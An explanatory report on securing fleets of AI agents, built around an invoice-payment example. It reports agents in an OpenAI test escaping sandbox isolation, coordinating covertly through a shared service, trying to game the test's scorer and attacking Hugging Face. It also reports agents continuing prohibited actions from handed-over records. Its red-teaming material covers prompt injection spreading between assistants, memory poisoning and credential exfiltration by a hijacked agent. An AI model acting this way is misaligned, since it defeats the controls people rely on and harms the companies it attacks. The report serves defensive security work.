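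The best evidence on newer models comes from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which tested assistants connected only through the documents their users exchanged. Each simulated user had an assistant with a private memory. The researchers planted one poisoned document in each of 36 simulated settings, which had 3 to 12 assistants each, and ran every setting twice per model. They counted an assistant as infected once its memory contained the attacker's goal.

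| Model | Assistants infected | Runs in which the attack passed along a chain of at least four assistants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

The researchers had to tailor the attack to each model. This took 4,002 development jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. Luna had also held up well at a comparable stage of its search, so they infer that stronger models make an attack more expensive but don't rule it out. That is a guess from one model's history, but a company that could lose money to such an attack should probably assume it is right.

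An agent can also cause harm when it continues someone else's bad work. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks in areas such as finance and incident response. The agents caused harm in 0 to 5 per cent of cases on normal versions of the tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then gave them a record of earlier work that stopped just before a prohibited action, and told them to continue. The agents now caused harm in 40 to 95 per cent of cases, which was 5 to 45 percentage points more than when a user asked for the same action directly. Each of the four main model set-ups ran each task only once. A modified model wrote the bad records, so the experiment doesn't show how often a bad handover would occur.

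The evidence on how honest mistakes spread is weaker. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a model of spread to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each of three layouts: a hub, a chain, and a group in which every agent could message all the others. To get a clean signal, it tracked a meaningless random codeword. This measures how readily agents repeat what they receive, but they have no reason to question a codeword, while a checker might notice a real mistake such as a wrong price.

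### A simple model of spread

Wu and colleagues borrow a model from epidemiology, in which R is the average number of new cases each case produces. In its simplest form, R = d × q, where d is the number of agents an affected agent passes material to before someone corrects or stops it, and q is the chance that each recipient takes on the fault.

Suppose each affected agent contacts four others, and each contact has a 0.4 chance of passing on the fault. R is then 1.6, and new cases grow from 1 to 1.6, 2.56 and about 4.1 over three steps. With two contacts per agent, R is 0.8, new cases fall to 0.8, 0.64 and about 0.51, and the fault dies out. Halving the chance of transmission to 0.2 while keeping four contacts has the same effect.

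R is only an average. At four independent contacts, there is a 13 per cent chance (0.6⁴) that the first agent affects nobody, and about a 23 per cent chance that the fault eventually dies out unaided. A fault that dies out can still do a lot of damage first. When R is below 1, the total number of cases, including the first, averages 1 ÷ (1 − R). For an R of 0.8 that makes five, as many agents as the whole invoice fleet. (In a fleet that small the true average would be lower, because affected agents keep contacting one another.)

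In larger simulations with 30 assistants, *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that each assistant infected early on passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. This number, R, fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Of the infected assistants, 53 per cent infected nobody, while the most prolific 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. In the invoice fleet, the coordinator is the most widely read agent, so it is the one most worth protecting.

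The calculation assumes that each contact is independent, which is doubtful when all the agents run on the same model. If 40 per cent of injections work on every copy of the model and 60 per cent work on none, the average chance of transmission is still 0.4, and R with two contacts is still 0.8. But an injection that has worked on one agent will work on every agent it reaches, so its own R is 2 and it spreads. With four contacts, the chance that an injection works on all four rises from 2.6 per cent (0.4⁴) to 40 per cent.

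Real fleets fall between these extremes, since agents with the same model can have different instructions and tools. However, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* found that a prompt that worked well on one agent was likely to work on others. Wu and colleagues also warn that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. The risk is greater if attackers can rent the same model, because they can test wordings in private and send only the ones that work.

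### Signed and typed messages

A company can require each message between agents to carry a cryptographic signature and a record of which agent wrote it, for which task, and whose work it draws on. The receiving agent's harness checks the signature and sets unsigned messages aside. Paul and Nandy tested this with three other defences. The attacks succeeded at the following rates, in per cent:

| Defence | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Coordinator's decisions |
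|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the agents' prompts | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Warnings and signed messages | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Warnings and checks on everything entering or leaving an agent | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Warnings and tools limited by role | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Warnings and monitoring of message traffic | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All of these | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Signing messages cut attacks between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent. Paul and Nandy explain that injected text can't forge a signature. That explanation fits messages an outsider slips into the system, but it applies less well to a hijacked reader, whose harness would sign a poisoned record with a genuine key. A signature establishes who sent a message, but not whether its contents are true or whether the sender had the authority to make the request, which depends on the sender's delegated credentials.

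Typed messages, which use fixed fields instead of sentences, restrict what an agent can send. The payer already needs them, and they can also protect the coordinator. If the checker can report only "match", "discrepancy" or "file unavailable", it can't pass on a supplier's invented story about a system failure. The checker can still choose the wrong code, so "file unavailable" should send the invoice to the clerk and never straight to payment.

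Paul and Nandy ran the closest test of typing. Their check at each agent's boundary combined a required format, a length limit and a classifier that looked for instructions. It cut attacks through tool results from 43 to 9.5 per cent, but attacks between agents stayed at 31 per cent, although the check covered those messages too. The classifier also wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of harmless material. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages in their typical workflow, about 30 per cent of workflows would have at least one false alarm.

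Paul and Nandy report that 4.2 per cent of attacks succeeded overall with every control switched on, but their figures for the four kinds of attack average about 3.2 per cent. More seriously, the 50 variants of each attack stayed the same when the defences changed. They cite research in which attackers who adapted to a defence succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. Their results are a good reason to use these controls together, but a company shouldn't expect them to stop 96 per cent of attacks.

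### Memory with a recorded origin

Screening for injected instructions does little to stop false statements. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 false statements to an agent's memory, where they made up 1.2 per cent of the entries. The agent's accuracy on a standard set of questions about past conversations fell from 85 to 30 per cent. The memory product's screening caught 83 per cent of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false statements. They contained no instructions, and the wording alone doesn't show that, for example, an account number is wrong.

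An alternative is to record the channel each entry came through and give less weight to entries from untrusted channels. In the product's default setting, this had no detectable effect. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32 to 70 per cent in a test where most of the untrusted material was harmless. But when the correct answers came through an untrusted channel, accuracy fell to 4 per cent, because the system had excluded them along with the false entries. Karunanidhi works for the company that makes the product, but this is less of a concern because the results do not favour it.

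The manufacturer would face the same difficulty, since most of what it knows about a supplier comes from that supplier. Karunanidhi proposes reserving a limited share of the retrieved entries for untrusted material, but hasn't built this. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping unverified notes in a separate store and moving them into trusted memory only through a controlled step, as short entries in a fixed format. This makes the memory less flexible, but a note about a new bank account would stay unverified until the clerk had phoned the supplier on the number already on file.

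The record of where information came from has to survive when an agent rewrites that information. When an agent summarises a web page, the summary looks like the agent's own note and no longer shows the outside source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) therefore proposes that a trusted monitor record the true origin, which no later summary or copy can change. According to Karunanidhi, no attacks succeeded in tests of the design, and there was no loss of legitimate use.

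*MemPoison* (2026) reports that some memory entries do harm only in combination, so checking each one as an agent saves it isn't enough. A note that one supplier has taken over another and a note of the new owner's bank account each look harmless, but together they redirect payments. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes more freely makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison. Some agents, probably including the one that makes payments, need no long-term memory.

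There is reason to doubt the most alarming claims about memory attacks. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one well-known attack, which reportedly planted its entries more than 95 per cent of the time, was tested largely in idealised conditions. Screening works better when the planted entry contains an instruction. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that looked for instructions from anyone other than the user caught every infected memory from the main attack, though it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Wiping an assistant's memory didn't end an outbreak, because infected documents still in circulation could reinfect it.

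### Limits on depth and budget

A depth limit caps how many times agents can hand a task on. In the invoice fleet, the coordinator may assign work to the other four agents, but they may not reassign it. The harness keeps the count, so an injected instruction can't reset it. If R is 1.6, a fault that can spread only two steps produces about 5 cases on average (1 + 1.6 + 2.56), instead of continuing to grow.

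A budget limits the total model calls, messages or euros that a task can use, and all the agents on the task have to share it. If each agent instead had its own allowance of 100 calls and could create three sub-agents, one task could use 100 + 300 + 900 = 1,300 calls after two levels of delegation. A shared limit also helps when an attack tries to keep agents running. In Paul and Nandy's test, attempts to stop the coordinator from ending a hijacked workflow succeeded 24 per cent of the time, but a counter outside the model would have ended the work anyway.

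Neither limit stops every failure. A false note in shared memory can reach the next task without any delegation, and the payer can send 10,000 euros to the wrong account in a single call. Tight limits also interrupt work on difficult but legitimate invoices, so the manufacturer would have to base the limits on its records of how many steps normal work takes.

### Different models for checking and acting

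If the checker and the payer run on different models, an attacker has to fool both. Suppose 40 per cent of injections work against each model, and a fraudulent payment goes out only if both agents fail. If the agents share a model and fail on exactly the same injections, the fraud succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If they run on different models and their failures are independent, it succeeds 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

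Some indirect evidence supports this. The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had to be developed separately for each model, and the models that Wu and colleagues tested continued harmful work at widely different rates, from 40 to 95 per cent. Because the rates differ so much, the choice of the second model matters. Pairing the best model with the worst would leave a failure rate of 38 per cent even if their failures were fully independent, barely below the 40 per cent of the best model alone.

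Two models can also fail together because they read the same false record, so adding a second model does not replace checking the account number against the one on file, which an ordinary program can do. Different models are more useful for judgments that no fixed rule covers, such as whether a description of goods fits the purchase order. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams with a faulty agent performed better when agents could challenge one another's work or an inspector reviewed their messages.

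### Segmentation

Segmentation divides a fleet so that an agent can reach only the agents and systems its job requires. Five invoice agents that could all message one another would have 20 one-way links, but their work requires only eight, between the coordinator and each of the others. If the transmission chance is 0.4, each agent in the fully connected fleet passes a fault to an average of 1.6 of its four contacts, so the fault multiplies by 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 in two steps. In the segmented fleet, an outer agent has one contact and the coordinator has four, so the fault multiplies by 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 in two steps and tends to die out. The earlier caution about identical models applies here too.

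Isolation worked well in the experiments when it was enabled. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and the attack succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials across five models. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped it completely, but none of the deployments in the paper's survey of public configurations had enabled the controls that would stop it spreading. The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* relied on sending documents to the attacker's server, and a list of approved outside addresses would block that. An infected assistant could then pass the attack on only by reproducing it from memory, which loses parts of it.

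Limiting tools by role has a narrower effect. In Paul and Nandy's test, it stopped every attempt to use tools outside an agent's role, but instructions passed between agents succeeded as often as before. Messages between agents therefore need their own controls.

A company also has to test its partitions, because agents that look isolated on a diagram may still be connected. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, many of which run each agent in a container, a packaged environment meant to keep it separate. With mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, they sent random markers from one container to another over a network that the software had joined by default. Switching off the receiver's network stopped the transfer. Another system, Harbor, gave each session its own network and passed a similar test.

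### The agents OpenAI thought it had isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox and without permission to contact the others or the internet. Roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

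The agents all installed software through one internal service, which didn't keep its users' activity separate. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and went looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in the service and turned it into a message board. More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

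OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion at Hugging Face. Its report says that agents in training runs had left notes for one another through the same service in May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents using the service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new workloads a shared credential. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to leave messages. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

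These conditions were very different from those of an invoice fleet. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and most of the activity came from an internal research model that it never meant to release. METR's account is also limited, because its investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

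The incident also doesn't prove that the agents spread the idea to one another. Wu and colleagues note that agents may have found the board independently or through something their tasks had in common. Agents that run on the same model and face the same obstacle may find the same workaround without any contact, and limiting messages between them wouldn't prevent this.

Any service that one agent can write to and another can read from is a communication channel, whatever its official purpose. The invoice fleet has several, including the supplier files, the accounts and the payment references. To keep agents isolated, a company should give each one its own credential and its own area in such services, and write access only where its job requires it. OpenAI's clean-up shows why closing one channel isn't enough while the shared service remains. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue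 in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's later plans include more isolated sandboxes, tighter internet access and faster escalation of alarms.

The manufacturer's engineers can copy the test that Wu and colleagues ran on containers by placing a harmless random word wherever the reader can write, then checking whether the payer can retrieve it. The design lets the reader change only the record it returns to the coordinator, so if the word turns up anywhere else, the fleet has an undocumented link.

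## How should agents prove who they are and pass on authority?

A company can't keep its agents apart if they all use the same credential, but sharing one is common practice. In the usual arrangement, according to *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), a developer gives the first agent one broad credential, that agent passes it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools, and the model decides what to do with it.

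The credential is often an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. It is a bearer credential, so anyone with a copy can use it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agents because a key doesn't show who is using it, usually works for a long time and is hard to replace.

### One key for five agents

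Suppose the manufacturer gives all five invoice agents one key that works for the mailbox, the supplier files, the ledger and the bank. A fraudster hijacks the agent that reads invoices by hiding an instruction in one. This agent has no payment tool, but the bank accepts any request that comes with the key. If the agent can find the key in its working environment and has a tool that fetches web pages, it can send the key to the fraudster by requesting a page from the fraudster's server with the key in the address. The fraudster can then empty the company's bank account with 60 payments of 10,000 euros and change the ledger to hide the theft.

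The bank would see the same key on these payments as on the genuine ones, so its records wouldn't point to the reader. The company could stop the fraud only by cancelling the key, which would also stop the other four agents.

Kasselman and colleagues would never let the model see a credential. The harness would hold the key and attach it to requests, which would prevent this leak. But if the reader had a general tool for calling company systems, the harness would attach the broad key to any request the model made.

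### An identity for each agent

A workload identity is a cryptographic identity that a company issues to a running program rather than a person. The most established standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). Under SPIFFE, the payer's name is the company's domain followed by a path such as "invoices/payer". Any program could claim that name, so the payer also receives a private key and a certificate that ties the key to the name.

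When the payer starts up, a provisioning service checks evidence such as which machine it runs on, which software it contains and how the platform launched it. If the evidence matches the company's record of the payer, the service issues a short-lived certificate and keeps renewing it while the payer runs, so no engineer has to store or change a password.

Kasselman and colleagues give each agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the identity exists. This makes logs easier to follow, but it can hide a change of model, because the payer would still act as "invoices/payer" after switching to a new one. A credential may carry extra attributes, so the company could include the model version.

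A workload identity proves only which program is calling. If an attacker hijacks a payment agent, the agent still has its genuine certificate.

### On whose behalf

According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), when an agent asks a service to do something, the service should be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. A workload identity helps only with the first. For the other two, companies can use OAuth, a family of standards that lets someone give an app access to data such as their calendar without revealing their password. An authorization server issues the app a token that specifies what the app may do, at which service and until when.

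In OAuth, agents pass on authority through token exchange (RFC 8693), in which an agent trades a token for a new one to use in the next step. The new token identifies the person in its *sub* (subject) field and the agent in its *act* (actor) field. When the coordinator passes work to the payer, the payer becomes the actor and the coordinator's entry is nested inside the payer's. The nested entries record the delegation chain, which is the sequence of grants from a person through one or more agents to the agent that acts.

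Recording a chain of delegation doesn't reduce the permissions passed along it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that token exchange has no mechanism for computing a smaller set of permissions at each hand-over. Token exchange also doesn't restrict combinations of permitted actions. For example, the payer might be allowed to read the payment history and to send messages to suppliers, but the company would want to stop it from doing one straight after the other.

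### Tying a token to its holder

Ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer credentials too, so anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. Two standards fix this by tying the token to a private key.

With mutual TLS, the agent and the service each present a certificate when they open an encrypted connection. The agent's token contains a fingerprint of its certificate, and the service rejects the token if it arrives over a connection that uses a different certificate. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the agent's private key. This check fails when a proxy ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, because the service then sees the proxy's certificate.

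DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) works on each request instead of the connection. The agent signs a short statement of what it is requesting and when, and the service checks the signature against the key that the token specifies. The signature remains valid when the request passes through a proxy. But an attacker who intercepts a signed request could send it again, so each statement must expire quickly and include a unique number that the service accepts only once.

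### Tokens that can only shrink

Macaroons and Biscuit are capability tokens, which carry their own permissions and let any holder add restrictions but never remove them. Macaroons do this with a chain of codes. The issuing server has a secret key *k* and gives each macaroon an identifier *m*. It then computes

s₀ = HMAC(*k*, *m*)

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly produce the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. To add a restriction c₁, such as "at most 10,000 euros a payment", the holder uses the current code as the key for the next one:

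s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The holder passes on the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. A service that knows *k* can recompute the whole chain and check the final code. An agent that receives s₁ can't remove the restriction, because it would need s₀, which it can't recover.

An agent can therefore narrow a macaroon without contacting the server. But any service that checks macaroons needs the secret key, and whoever steals that key can create new ones. Biscuit avoids this by using public-key signatures, which a service can check but not create.

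### The attenuation rule

Attenuation is the rule that each step in a delegation chain can narrow authority and never widen it. If Pᵢ is the set of actions that token *i* permits and eᵢ is the time it expires, then at every hand-over

Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ and eᵢ₊₁ ≤ eᵢ

When an agent passes on authority, the next token permits only actions that the current one also permits, and it expires no later. Since this holds at every step, the last agent in a chain of any length can't do more than the person at the start, or act for longer.

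To apply the rule, software must be able to tell whether one permission lies within another. It can easily compare 7,400 euros with 10,000, but it can't tell whether "settle the dispute with the steel supplier" lies within "handle routine invoices" unless someone has defined both. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) finds that such orderings of permissions are still specific to each field of work. It also describes two other kinds of limit: a condition on using the authority (for example, only in the EU) and a maximum number of hand-overs.

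### From the clerk to the payer

Suppose the clerk logs in at 8:00 and authorises the coordinator to handle the morning's invoices. At 9:30, the checker reports that an invoice for 7,400 euros from a steel supplier matches its purchase order. Three tokens are now involved:

| Contents | Clerk's login | Coordinator's token | Payer's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Acting agent | None | Coordinator | Payer, for the coordinator |
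| Permission | Pay suppliers on the list, up to 100,000 euros a payment | Pay suppliers on the list, up to 10,000 euros a payment and 40,000 in total | Pay 7,400 euros once to the steel supplier's account on file, for invoice 2291 |
| Hand-overs left | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expires | 17:00 | 12:00 | 9:35 |
| Works only with | The clerk's key | The coordinator's key | The payer's key |
| Where to use it | Token service | Token service | Payment gateway |

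To get the payer's token, the coordinator uses its certificate to connect to the company's token service and presents its own token. The service checks that this token is genuine, still valid and tied to the coordinator's key. It also checks that the requested payment falls within the coordinator's permission and that the new token will expire before noon. Then it issues a token that works only with the payer's key.

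The payer presents this token to the payment gateway, a program that sits between the payer and the bank and holds the bank's key. The gateway checks the requested payment against the token and, if they agree, sends it, so the bank doesn't need to process the company's tokens.

A hijacked reader now has access only to the mailbox. A hijacked payer can't change the amount or the account, or pay twice. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a similar credential, the transaction token, for calls between parts of a service. Each token covers one transaction with fixed details, so an attacker who finds one in a crash report can't reuse it for a larger amount. A hijacked coordinator could still order up to 40,000 euros of wrong payments before noon, but only to suppliers on the list.

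Attenuation alone can't enforce the 40,000-euro limit, because it compares each token with its parent and not with the others. The coordinator could request ten tokens for 7,400 euros each, all narrower than its own, which together would permit 74,000 euros. The token service therefore has to keep a running total and refuse the sixth request, which would take the total to 44,400 euros. If the coordinator could narrow tokens by itself, as with macaroons, only the gateway could keep a total. A central service also lets the company cancel the clerk's grant and everything that follows from it in one place, but every payment then depends on that service being available.

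### Testing the design

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that works much like this token service and gateway combined, and attacked it. They assumed the attacker fully controls every model's output. They considered four attackers: one who tricks an agent into misusing its legitimate authority (the confused deputy), one who steals a token and uses it elsewhere, one who uses an injection to gain permissions beyond the agent's task, and one who takes over a sub-agent that has too much authority. All four succeeded against a typical set-up with one shared credential.

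They derived eight requirements from these threats and rated nine existing standards against them. For each requirement, the middle column lists the standards, other than MCP's own, that they judged able to meet it in full. OpenID Connect is a standard for logging people in.

| Requirement | Standards able to meet it in full | MCP's authorization rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every agent's authority to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |
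| Let each hand-over only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit | No |
| Tie each credential to its holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Partly |
| Issue credentials with short lives | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | SPIFFE | Partly |
| Make revocation take effect promptly everywhere | None | Partly |
| Keep a complete log that shows any tampering | None | No |
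| Make access decisions outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |

By these ratings, SPIFFE and Biscuit together would meet six of the eight requirements, and no standard fully meets the other two, revocation and logging. But Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to combine the pieces so that each hand-over produces a narrower, short-lived token tied to the next agent. The ratings are their own reading of the specifications and aren't fully consistent. In a second table, they rate MCP lower on replacing keys and on revocation, and higher on logging.

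They also looked for the eight protections in three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found none switched on by default. None of the frameworks is presented as a way to control access, so developers who use them have to add these protections. The finding has some independent support from an audit by Mellafe Zuvic, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, which found that LangGraph and two other products don't recheck each action's details before carrying it out.

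The broker stopped all four adversaries and resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 with a shared credential. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, while a call to a model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more.

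The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 is less impressive than it looks. The 8,100 is the number of actions in a simulated environment, and the 1.5 is the size of the tasks the researchers assigned. They could have made the ratio as large as they liked by enlarging the environment, which is why they emphasise instead that the broker's figure doesn't depend on its size. In a company, the result would depend on how narrowly someone defined each task.

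The forgery test mostly shows that the broker's 160 lines of code contain no gross mistake, since a sound signature check should reject practically all random or altered tokens. The broker failed the more informative test, accepting a stolen token when the attacker could present the victim's workload identity. The whole design therefore depends on the service that issues identities. The timing also leaves out the network delay between an agent and a real broker, though this would probably still be small compared with the model's delay.

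Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells an access-control product for agents, and they haven't released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat the tests. They ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of a language model. For the others, they inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read MCP's specification. This evidence is enough to show what the frameworks lack, but not how well the broker would work in a company where agents need unusual permissions every day.

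### What a credential can't settle

A confused deputy misuses authority it legitimately has, so a broker that only checks whether an action is permitted won't necessarily stop it. The broker in Dantuluri and Sundi's test presumably blocked the misuse because it fell outside the narrowed permission.

In the invoice fleet, a dishonest supplier on the approved list could bill 7,400 euros for steel it never delivered. The purchase order matches, the coordinator requests a token for exactly that payment, and every check in the chain succeeds. Stopping this takes evidence from outside the chain, such as a delivery note signed by a warehouse worker. A token to pay an approved vendor wouldn't stop OpenAI's subscription renewal either.

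Someone also has to decide what the first token permits. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn a task in ordinary language into a list of permissions, but they leave that step out of their draft. Some designs let a model choose the permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system that chooses them according to the meaning of the task and then uses macaroons to stop later agents from widening them. If a prompt injection influences the original choice, every later token will be based on the wrong permissions, even if each one is narrowed correctly.

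For routine invoices, the manufacturer can avoid this by having an ordinary program fill in the payer's token from the purchase order and the supplier file, without using any text from the invoice. This works because thousands of invoices follow the same pattern. A program can't do the same for a task like settling a dispute, because the agent may need old emails, a delivery record or permission to offer a discount, and no one knows which at the start. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds demonstration systems with technology vendors, asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

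One answer is to start an agent with few permissions and add more when it needs them. In MCP, if an agent's token doesn't cover an action, the server tells the software connecting the agent to it which permissions are required, and that software can request a new token. But under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the new request should include the old permissions as well as the new ones, so that the agent keeps the access it needs for other work. The agent's authority can therefore keep growing over a long session. The manufacturer could counter this by starting a new session for each invoice.

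Asking a person to approve each addition also helps only if the approval reaches the system that grants access. Kasselman and colleagues warn that clicking "yes" in an agent's own window isn't authorization. The authorization server has to get the person's approval directly, for example through an app on their phone, before it issues the token.

### The agent's name or the user's?

Agents often log in as a person, for example by operating a web browser where that person is already signed in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation. It works with existing systems and limits the agent to the person's permissions. However, it gives the agent all of those permissions, and services can't tell the agent from the person. A payer that logged in as the clerk could make payments up to 100,000 euros, and its mistakes would appear in the logs as the clerk's.

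Several companies that answered NIST's consultation want agents to have their own identities. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Okta asked for "first-class digital identities" and Ericsson called agents "new insiders". Okta sells identity management and would benefit from such a requirement, but NIST came to a similar view in October. Its *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as treating each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it.

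An agent with its own identity and permissions can become a confused deputy when several people use it. Suppose the manufacturer lets its sales staff ask the checker questions, and the checker can read every supplier's bank details. A trainee who isn't allowed to open the supplier files could get the details by asking the checker. If the checker logged in as the trainee, the request would fail.

A token that names both the person and the agent resolves most of this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends one, and Kasselman and colleagues require services to take both names into account. The safest rule is to allow only what both may do:

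P = P(person) ∩ P(agent)

The trainee then can't use the checker to see bank details, and the payer can't use the clerk's higher payment limit.

The rule is harder to apply when no person is involved, such as when an invoice arrives at 3 a.m. and starts the fleet while the clerk is asleep. The clerk could leave a standing grant in place overnight, but the record would then name the clerk for payments the clerk never saw. Kasselman and colleagues also allow an agent to obtain a token on its own behalf. This seems the more honest choice for unattended work, provided that the agent's permissions are narrow and the company has named an owner who is accountable for the agent.

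### Where the standards stand

Kasselman and colleagues, who work for six companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, wrote their draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They explain how to apply SPIFFE, OAuth and related standards to agents, and propose no new protocol. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft and replaced it with one of its own. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it.

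Proposals still differ on which token field should hold the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues use *client_id*, whereas token exchange uses *act*. A service that checks only one of these fields could miss an agent named in the other, so a company that buys agents and business systems from different vendors should check which field each product uses.

MCP's authorization rules, in the revision of 28 July 2026, rely on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. Each token works with only one server, and that server may not pass it on to another service. This stops a malicious tool from using an agent's token elsewhere. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, adds that client software must now check which authorization server sent a response, if the response includes that information, and must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. But the tokens are still bearer tokens,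 so anyone who steals one can use it with the server it was meant for. Authorization remains optional, and the rules don't apply to tools that run on the agent's own machine and take their credentials from its environment.

Many servers fall well short of these rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, more than 40 per cent of which offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. For most companies, these missing or faulty checks are probably a more urgent problem than the lack of a standard for narrowing tokens.

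The NCCoE's work is at an early stage. Its concept paper of February 2026 drew more than 600 responses, and Biometric Update reports that NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't yet meet all ten principles. The NCCoE plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with example systems. In mid-November, however, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still called the project "potential" and invited comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which US agencies must now say instead of AI.)

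NIST says companies can already issue tightly scoped tokens that work with only one service, so they don't have to wait for the guide. It warns, though, that moving to modern protocols doesn't by itself remove broad permissions. NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse. The manufacturer could now give each of its five agents an identity and move the bank's year-long key from the payer to a gateway, but it would have to write its own rules for narrowing each token.

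## Where should limits be enforced if the model can be manipulated?

A narrow token protects the manufacturer only if something checks it before money moves. An enforcement point is a component outside the model that allows or blocks a requested action. The payment gateway is an enforcement point because it checks each of the payer's requests against the payer's token before contacting the bank. A company can also put checks in the model's instructions, the harness, the bank's own rules, the sandbox and the network. These checks differ in the information available to them and in whether an attacker's text can change the result.

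### One payment request

Suppose a fraudster copies a steel supplier's invoice for 7,400 euros, changes the bank account and emails the copy to the company. The agents accept the new account, and the payer requests a payment to it.

| Place | What it can check | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | Whether the payment seems to follow a policy such as "pay only accounts on file" | Any case where outside text persuades the model | Whoever writes the prompt |
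| Harness | Whether the payer has a payment tool, and whether the request is in the right format | Whether a correctly formatted account belongs to the supplier | The agent's developers, or a vendor that runs the platform |
| Tool gateway | Whether the payment fits the task: this invoice, this amount, this account | Requests that reach the bank another way; mistakes in the task itself | The company's security team |
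| Payment system's rules | The 10,000-euro limit and the supplier list, for every payment from any source | Why the company is paying | The finance department and the bank |
| Sandbox | Which files, programs and connections the agent can use | Misuse of a permitted tool | The infrastructure team |
| Network exit | Which outside addresses the agent can reach | What a permitted message contains | The network team |

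The model's instructions have already failed to prevent the request to pay the fraudster, and the harness passes it because the account number is correctly formatted. The gateway blocks it because the token allows payment only to the account on file. Without a gateway, the bank would still refuse the payment because the fraudster isn't on the supplier list. The sandbox and the network exit wouldn't stop the request because the paying agent is using its normal tool to contact its normal address.

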